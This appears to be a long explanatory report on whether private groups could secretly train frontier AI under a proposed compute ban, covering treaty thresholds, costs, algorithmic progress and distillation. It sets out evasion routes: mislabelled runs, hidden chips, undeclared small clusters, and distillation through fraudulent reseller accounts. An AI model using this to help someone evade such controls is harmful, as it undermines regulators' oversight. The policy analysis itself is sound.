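# Corporations, wealthy individuals and criminal groups as clandestine frontier AI developers

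## What would count as secret frontier AI development by a private group?

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Several research groups have proposed that governments forbid training AI models above a set size, except in authorised projects. If governments adopted such a rule internationally (a frontier ban), a clandestine developer would be a company, very rich individual or criminal organisation that trained a forbidden model and hid the work from the authorities.

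No frontier ban exists, and no clandestine private frontier project has come to light. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as chip prices, prosecutions of chip smugglers and past cases of private groups hiding other activities from the state. The question still matters when deciding whether a ban is worthwhile. Its advocates admit that it would require large sacrifices, and many of these would be wasted if private groups could continue in secret.

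### What training takes, and why proposed bans act on chips

Modern AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. To train a model, the developer repeatedly runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them. A long first phase, called pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Later and usually shorter phases, called post-training, adapt it to particular tasks.

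A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, usually by comparison with one Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at peak. Any collection of hardware with that speed counts as one H100-equivalent. Since the total is speed multiplied by time, a few chips running for years can do as much computation as thousands running for a week. A compute threshold, the amount of computation or hardware above which a rule applies, can therefore limit the total, the speed or both.

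Besides chips, a frontier project needs data, electricity and skilled people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the continuous power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide with the skills to advance the field. Chips are easier to track than these other inputs, because they are physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas people carry their knowledge in their heads, data is easy to copy, and every factory uses electricity. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (Koopmanschap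 and Barten, 2026).

This is why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They add that distributed training, which means training one model on many separate groups of chips linked by networks, will increasingly let many data centres act as one.

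The focus on hardware is also a compromise. Regulators would do better to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and use computation as the available proxy. The proxy is imperfect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on computation would not by itself pause AI development, because better data and methods would keep increasing what a developer can get from the permitted amount.

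### The ban proposed in November 2025

The most detailed draft is an annotated treaty text by Scher and colleagues in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its initial Executive Council, each with a veto. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

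Under the central rules, parties would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval and monitoring, with American and Chinese inspectors on site and a list of permitted techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect would count as post-training, and the prohibition would begin at 10^23 FLOP. The Technical Body could authorise exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but the Council could veto them.

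A second set of rules covers hardware. Within 120 days, each party would have to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and move it into a declared facility open to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a shared task. The last criterion covers owners who split a cluster across several addresses. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

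The 16-chip limit is based on how long training would take. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at low numerical precision and half of peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with the largest permitted undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored band easily but would find the prohibited one impractical. Post-training is harder to prevent. A group that started from an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) could pass the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days on 16 chips it never had to declare. The agreement also forbids this use of small clusters, but inspectors would not be monitoring them.

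The numbers are provisional. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same limits under a different governing body and describes them as best guesses. Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the MIRI text with three more from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table follows their comparison, and the conversions into H100-equivalents are simple division.

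| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Monitors or licenses training above | Monitors or licenses hardware above | Prohibits hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100-equivalents) | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000) |
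| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000) |

Whether a private group could evade a ban on training depends on the ban's compute threshold, which determines how much the group would have to hide. The strictest and loosest prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in two years takes 16 H100s, which fit in a couple of server cabinets. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes about 16,000 H100s, which would need about 16 megawatts of power and cost half a billion dollars at the 2025 price.

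A person who kept 20 undeclared H100s to run existing models would violate the MIRI agreement's hardware rules, but would not be a clandestine developer because they would not be training anything. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis implies three routes to forbidden training: a declared facility can run a prohibited job under a false description, newly made chips can go missing on their way to a declared facility, or chips that existed before the ban can stay hidden. The developer's motive would make no difference under the MIRI text, which presumes that unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence.

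### Companies, wealthy individuals and criminal groups

Private developers differ in money, in what the law can do to them and in why they would bother.

A company may already lawfully have everything a secret project needs. An AI developer or cloud provider has chips, data, engineers and a power contract on the day a ban takes effect, and its easiest way to cheat would be to mislabel a training run inside a declared facility. It is also more exposed than a wealthy individual or criminal group, because it has employees who can report it, auditors, licences to lose and assets within reach of a court. Companies are usually motivated by profit, and a secret model is hard to sell, although the firm could use it internally or pass it off as an older, permitted one. Finke expects organisations with an economic stake in frontier AI to work hard at satisfying whatever conditions would relax a ban.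 For most companies, that legal route is probably more attractive than cheating.

Wealthy individuals answer to no shareholders and can fund a project that will never earn anything. Many people could spend half a million dollars on chips, but far fewer could spend half a billion. Such a person would risk prison and frozen assets, and would still have to hire a team and trust it. The motive might be conviction, power, or fear that somebody else is already doing the same. Scher and colleagues suggest that whoever developed a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted might gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and someone who believed that would not be put off by a poor financial return.

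Criminal groups have cash and smuggling routes, and one more offence would add little to their legal risk. But they have few AI researchers and would have to launder their money before buying specialised hardware. Downloading or stealing a model may also serve their purposes more cheaply than training one.

The categories overlap. A billionaire may own the company that does the work, and any of the three could buy through a front company, which hides who is paying.

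### Two meanings of "frontier"

People who ask whether a private group could "build frontier AI" in secret may have either of two aims in mind, and the answer can differ between them.

One way for a secret project to count as frontier development is to match the newest models. Without a ban, that standard keeps rising because the leading developers keep spending more, and a hidden project would have to keep pace with them. A ban would slow or stop the rise, at least outside authorised projects.

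The other is to cross a fixed level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, for example because it could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, has cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 a little over six years from now. Some of the progress came in jumps, including a 7.2-fold saving that the same research attributes to the transformer, the architecture on which current language models rest. If the trend continued indefinitely, ordinary consumer computers would eventually suffice. The MIRI proposal therefore restricts research into AI methods as well as training. Progress probably wouldn't continue at a factor of three once open publication stopped, and a hidden group might have to rely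 mostly on what was publicly known when the ban began.

The fixed danger level matters most for a ban meant to prevent catastrophe, but nobody knows where it is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately set their limit low, at 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times that amount. A private group that secretly repeated that training run would be a clandestine developer under the MIRI text, but it would still be well behind the leading companies and might create no new danger. Breaking the ban is the lowest of these thresholds, and most of the disagreement about private groups is over how far beyond it they could get.

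### Why most studies assume that states would cheat

Research on verifying such agreements has mostly focused on governments. Scher and Thiergart focus on how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance. They assume that governments play a major part in AI development and that the cheaters are well-resourced states, leaving "less capable adversaries" to later work. For Finke, the risk from outside an agreement comes from countries that have not signed it. The MIRI draft singles out countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects inside it as threats to its survival.

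There are good reasons for this. Treaties bind states, and a state that takes a treaty seriously can enforce it on its own citizens through police, courts and company law, powers no outside inspector has over a government. A state hiding a project can close its airspace, order its utilities to keep quiet and protect those involved. Safeguards that work against a state should mostly work against a private group without state protection, at least for projects of similar size.

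Private groups become a greater concern as the computation needed for a violation falls. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that more actors could then commit one, and that enforcement is likely to fail first at finding hidden hardware. Scher and colleagues already see a small version of this problem, because private citizens could assemble an undeclared cluster from "loose" chips bought one or a few at a time. In their draft, they ask only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales of such chips, because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once the large clusters are registered. That expectation may hold when the agreement begins, but it would need revisiting each time a smaller cluster became able to reach the danger level.

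### Where matters stood in late 2026

Political interest in a ban on superintelligence grew during 2026 but did not produce one. On 23 September, American lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day, Miotti (2026) was still calling for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

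Diplomacy was more cautious. The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the U.S. government's current name for AI.) The supply chain accord commits the United States and nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. This would help enforce any future ban, but the accord doesn't limit what anyone may train.

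President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes Trump opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology. It quotes Yassamin Ansari too, a member of Congress who was still calling for a ban on superintelligence in late November.

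## How much computing power and money would it take?

The chips and money needed to break a frontier ban depend mainly on the size of the training run. Training never reaches an H100's peak speed, because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from one another. A well-run project might average 40% of the peak, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second (3.5 × 10^19 a day). At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is a month for 1,000 H100s or five years for 16.

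Scher and colleagues' estimate of two years for the same 16 chips assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, and slightly better use of that speed. Some developers do train this way. The figures below assume slower 16-bit arithmetic, so a very capable team could cut them by more than half.

The cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same conversion for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 chip from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. One-year contracts are cheaper, at $2.35 an hour in March 2026 according to Akash Network, a marketplace for rented chips. The table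 uses the Akash and Nebius prices as a range. Its last column multiplies the number of chips needed by the July purchase price of a single H100 without a server, which was $25,000 to $35,000 according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026).

| Training run | H100 chip-days | H100s needed to finish in a year | Rent for the run | Price of buying those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 79 | $1.6–3.1 million | $2.0–2.8 million |
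| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 790 | $16–31 million | $20–28 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 7,900 | $160–310 million | $200–280 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 14.5 million | 40,000 | $0.8–1.6 billion | $1.0–1.4 billion |

The last row is the estimated size of the training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, used about a fifth as much computation, which puts it near the 10^26 row.

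A clandestine developer would probably buy chips rather than rent them, since a cloud provider can see who its customers are and may have to report them. Buying a chip costs about as much as renting one from Nebius for nine months.

Anyone who waited for hardware to get cheaper in 2026 would have paid more. The price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, although buyers had expected rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to surging demand for AI coding tools and open models, and to newly funded AI companies buying capacity. Rents kept rising, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the increase between January and October at 35%, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты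 Nvidia* (2026), gives 54%, possibly because it compares the rent with the chip's expected value after normal depreciation.

### What the rental figure leaves out

The assumption of 40% utilization is optimistic for a group working in hiding. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% in pre-training for the Chinese companies they studied, and less in the later phase when a model learns by trial and error. At 15%, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 78,000 chip-days and costs over $8 million at Nebius's price.

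Leaving out experiments understates the cost much more. Before a final run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If a secret project had the same proportions, its total computing bill would be four to ten times the cost of its final run. A project with a final run of 10^24 FLOP would then spend $14–33 million on computing at Nebius's price, and one at Grok 4's scale would spend $7–16 billion.

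Those multiples may be too high for a group that only wants to repeat what others have done, because it could use published methods and skip most of the exploration. MiniMax was following the leaders, and its higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai was also following them and its share is similar to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question. A project that copies a known model would probably fall near or below the bottom of the range, and one that tries to surpass the public state of the art would probably fall near the top.

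Research staff can cost almost as much as hardware. Epoch AI estimated that hardware accounted for 47–67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, research staff for 29–49% and energy for only 2–6%. A clandestine developer might have to pay higher wages, because it would be asking people to break the law and keep quiet about it. Large text collections are free to download, but OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated tasks on which their models practise.

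Nobody has measured the premium for buying chips in secret, but prices in China, where American export controls restrict sales of the H100, give a rough idea. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an offer of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 machine in September 2026. That is about $59,000 per chip, assuming the usual eight chips per machine, compared with $25,000–35,000 for a bare card elsewhere. Part of the difference pays for the rest of the server, and SMM warns that one quote is weak evidence of market prices. On this evidence, the premium would at most double the hardware bill and would matter far less than the cost of experiments.

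### How fast the requirement falls

If better methods and data cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, the requirement falls from 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 500, in ln(500) / ln(r) years. Researchers disagree widely about r.

The threefold reduction that Scher and colleagues cite comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team, estimates a sixfold reduction. The highest figures, 16 and 60, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, also the lead author of the draft treaty. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, reviews these studies and gives a best guess of ten. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025),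 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for only a 2.1-fold reduction a year between 2012 and 2023.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Years from 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 8.4 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2.2 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.5 |

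At the fastest rate, counted from Grok 4's release, someone could train a model as capable as Grok 4 with 10^24 FLOP in early 2027. At the threefold rate, this would be possible in 2031.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The threefold estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, while MIRI's covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, which improved greatly in those years as developers taught models to reason at length before answering.

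Ho and colleagues use a different method to estimate how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then estimated how much capability a developer gains from extra computation alone, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained by the same recipe. They attributed the remaining improvement to better methods. The result depends heavily on which Llama generation they use. The first two suggest that the computation needed falls by a factor of four or five a year, and the third suggests a factor of 20. Their full range runs from 1 to 50.

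MIRI used a more direct method. For each level of capability, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least computation and measured how quickly that minimum fell. It fell 16-fold or 60-fold per year, depending on how he combined the levels. He does not fully trust the higher number, and expects about 20-fold over the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200. A few unusual models can distort this method's results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with a fifth of the computation, and Epoch AI points out in an essay that naively extrapolating from that pair implies a 244-million-fold improvement per year. Some developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress.

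Despite these problems, MIRI is measuring what matters most here, because a clandestine developer would be trying to catch up with a capability that somebody else had already reached. One advantage of following is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the stronger model's ability with 3% of the computation. But distillation only helps a group approach the stronger model's ability. If a ban froze the best available models, a secret project could use them to catch up cheaply but would then have to go further by its own efforts.

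Gundlach and colleagues raise the more basic objection that much of the measured progress may only be available to developers with a lot of computation. They removed recent innovations from a small transformer one at a time and found that together they had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Then they compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within their tests. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attribute most of the progress to two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Someone training with only 10^16 FLOP might have gained as little as a factor of 20 in a decade.

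This evidence is suggestive but thin. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so drawing conclusions about large models requires extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. A secret run at 10^24 FLOP would be large by these standards, and it could use every method already known to work at that scale. But a technique discovered in a run 500 times larger might not work equally well in the secret run.

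### Why a ban would slow the fall

All these rates come from years when companies could freely publish, hire and build ever larger clusters. A ban would change that. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on computation, including legal ones, to slow progress in methods as well, because some innovations look unremarkable in small tests and prove valuable only at scale. Researchers who cannot run large tests may never find them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a developer lacks the computation to use them. In that case, a group limited to 10^24 FLOP would eventually stop making progress, however good its ideas were.

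The MIRI draft's limits on research would slow progress further, and a hidden group would have no new frontier models to distil. For example, if a ban cut the yearly reduction in the computing power needed from sixfold to twofold, the requirement would take nine years to fall from 5 × 10^26 to 10^24, instead of three and a half.

How much a ban would achieve depends on where past progress came from. According to Epoch AI's essay, most of it probably came from better data, through careful filtering and text written by other models. Improving data needs less computation than testing new designs at scale, so it would be easier to continue in secret. If the essay is right, a ban would slow the fall less than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

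A ban would not undo the progress made before it began, because the methods would already be public. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that by the time their proposed agreement took effect, a model trained at its limit could be much more capable than one trained at the same scale in 2025.

Controls on chip-making would also slow the fall in cost. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips today, so a hidden developer would have to use ordinary chips, old stock or diverted chips. However, chips hidden on the first day of a ban could remain useful for most of a decade. Nvidia's six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January, and its V100, nearly ten years old, still runs some mid-sized language models.

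### The newest models keep getting more expensive

The cost of reaching any fixed capability falls over time, but the cost of matching the leaders has risen every year. Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections, partly from a consultancy, of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027. Growth may have slowed a little. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds a roughly tenfold increase from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026, or about a doubling each year.

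These figures are lower than the table's rental cost for a run of Grok 4's size would suggest, because they spread a chip's price over its working life and leave out a cloud provider's profit. They also exclude most of what the leading developers spend. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That includes serving customers as well as research. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

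No secret project could keep up with the leading developers' spending. If a ban stopped those developers, a secret project would no longer need to keep up, and the cost of reaching their level would keep falling.

### Who could pay

MiniMax and Z.ai, two mid-sized AI companies, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on computation for research in the twelve months that Denain and Wu examined for each. Either could have paid several times over for a 10^25 FLOP training run alone, without experiments. With the usual share of spending on experiments, the project would cost $140–330 million, which could use up either company's whole budget or exceed it. Neither could have afforded a model on the scale of Grok 4.

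A person with exactly $1 billion could finance that 10^25 FLOP project with between a seventh and a third of their fortune, if they could turn enough of it into cash. A 10^26 FLOP project with experiments would cost $1.4–3.3 billion, so it would require a fortune of several billion. Only the very richest people could pay for a project on the scale of Grok 4, and they would struggle to do it quietly. Musk said in October 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy AI chips and expand its data centres, but lenders of such sums want to know what the money is for.

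Criminal groups don't publish accounts, so any comparison has to be hypothetical. A group with $50 million a year to spare after laundering could fund a 10^24 project, including experiments, with one year's surplus. It would have to save for three to seven years to fund a 10^25 project.

These limits would loosen quickly if the computation required kept falling. At the sixfold annual rate, with constant rental prices, the cost of the final training run for a model of Grok 4's ability would drop from $0.8–1.6 billion to $140–260 million after one year, $23–43 million after two and $4–7 million after three. A mid-sized company could afford the run in about a year, and the hypothetical criminal group could in two. At the threefold rate, both would take somewhat less than twice as long.

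A capability dangerous enough to justify a ban would probably take more computing power to develop at first than Grok 4 did. If it initially needed 10^28 FLOP, twenty times Grok 4's total, its cost would fall to each of these prices 1.7 years later than Grok 4's at the sixfold rate and 2.7 years later at the threefold rate.

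## Could a small team do it?

Most companies that train leading models employ thousands of people. A group running a secret project would want as few as possible, since each extra person might reveal it. So even a group with enough money and chips has to find out whether a few dozen people can do the work.

### Small companies that came close

Several young companies have trained strong models with small teams. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. Ten months later, with a few dozen employees, it released Mistral Large, which it ranked second to GPT-4 among models that outside programmers could pay to use. Its chief executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that training had cost less than €20 million. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team of twelve, and four months later the company presented a model it rated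 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Three later companies published enough information to estimate how much compute their training runs used. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens in the training data.

| Model and developer | Release | Staff | Estimated training run | Cost given by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
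| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | December 2024 | about 200 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.6 million, final run only |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot | July 2025 | a few hundred | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | none |
| Trinity Large, Arcee AI | January 2026 | about 30 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $20 million, including wages |

All three runs exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft. Arcee, an American start-up, is the closest match to a small clandestine developer. It had never trained anything near the size of Trinity Large, and it spent six months on the project, including 33 days of pre-training on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. But it had help from two outside companies that a secret team would struggle to get: DatologyAI prepared the training data, and Prime Intellect supplied the cluster. Trinity Large also wasn't a frontier model in 2026, and Arcee compared it with open models released the year before.

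These examples are also biased towards success, because start-ups seldom publicise a training run that went badly.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training V3 is the best-known evidence that frontier training can be cheap, and people often misread it. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

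The chip-hours are plausible, because they imply that the hardware ran at about a third of its peak speed, which is normal for a well-run project. Most of the dispute was about what DeepSeek had spent before the final run. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.6 billion on servers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies. Neither had seen DeepSeek's accounts, and Amodei was making a case for stricter export controls.

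Someone repeating V3 would pay more than the first figure and far less than the second. The final run used 2,048 chips, or 4% of the fleet that SemiAnalysis described, and the rest could serve customers or train other models. If the final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as final runs did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, that computing would total $25–58 million. Arcee's $20 million for a run less than half the size is reasonably consistent with that range.

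Later training added little to the cost. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had cost $294,000 in computing. That figure also excludes the cost of V3.

### Starting from someone else's model

A team can skip pre-training by downloading an open-weight model. In 2025, Prime Intellect spent two months training INTELLECT-3 on 512 H200 chips, starting from a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Even if those chips averaged only a tenth of their peak speed, the work took more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's limit for post-training.

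Small teams can now start from much stronger models. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests and trailed only the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban could stop websites from hosting such a model, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

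K3's size makes it somewhat harder for a small team to run or train. At four bits per parameter it takes up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding it in memory would take 18 H100s, and running it would take more memory. Someone with the 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves undeclared would have to keep part of the model in slower memory. Further training would take several times as much memory, though methods that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters need less.

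Theft could provide what developers do not publish. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Parameters can leak too. Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. The quantity of data would not stop a capable thief, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. AI developers presumably guard their best models more closely than that provider guarded its files.

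For a ban, the main risk is that a thief uses the stolen model as the starting point for further training.

### Copying through distillation

Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without access to its parameters. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported Chinese companies doing this to their models.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers who spread the requests over many accounts. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts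 at once.

Most of the requests were about coding, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

This was very little text compared with the amount used in pre-training. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Answers from a strong model improve a model more per token than ordinary web pages do, but a campaign of this size could only improve the later phases of training. The copier would still need a good pre-trained model of its own.

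None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* reported that Moonshot had not commented on the claim. China's Commerce Ministry rejected it, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, saying that the accusers had no evidence, that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for the charge to make sense, and that many American companies distil Chinese models.

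The ministry's argument about timing is weak. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But the public evidence against K3 is not strong either. According to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, but a model could learn to do this from Claude's writing on the open web. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

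Anthropic renewed its accusations in September, saying that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts and, in one case, had sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reported that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic also accused, did not respond. That month, three American security agencies called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop.

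Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against them, and outsiders cannot check its records. Its account is still credible evidence that copying on this scale took place, but it is much less certain how much of K3's ability came from copying.

Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and caught MiniMax before the resulting model came out. A clandestine developer that sent millions of requests to a commercial provider would risk the same exposure. Providers cannot see someone distilling an open-weight model on private chips, so their monitoring can only protect models whose weights are not available for download.

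### Skills that come from practice

Published methods leave out much of what engineers learn by using them. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months, and its engineers kept a public logbook of the problems. Two years later, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. By then its software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to make a major intervention only three times.

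A small secret run would be easier to manage. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 800 H100s would stop once every two or three days, and a few competent engineers could handle that. Skill in running very large clusters would matter more for a project on the scale of Grok 4, but such a project would also be much harder to hide.

Preparing data takes more people. Developers have to filter text, generate new examples and find out which mixture produces a better model. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 people who labelled and graded training data, according to *Business Insider*. A secret team could use another model for some of this work. Anthropic's account suggests that its competitors used Claude to write training tasks and grade answers.

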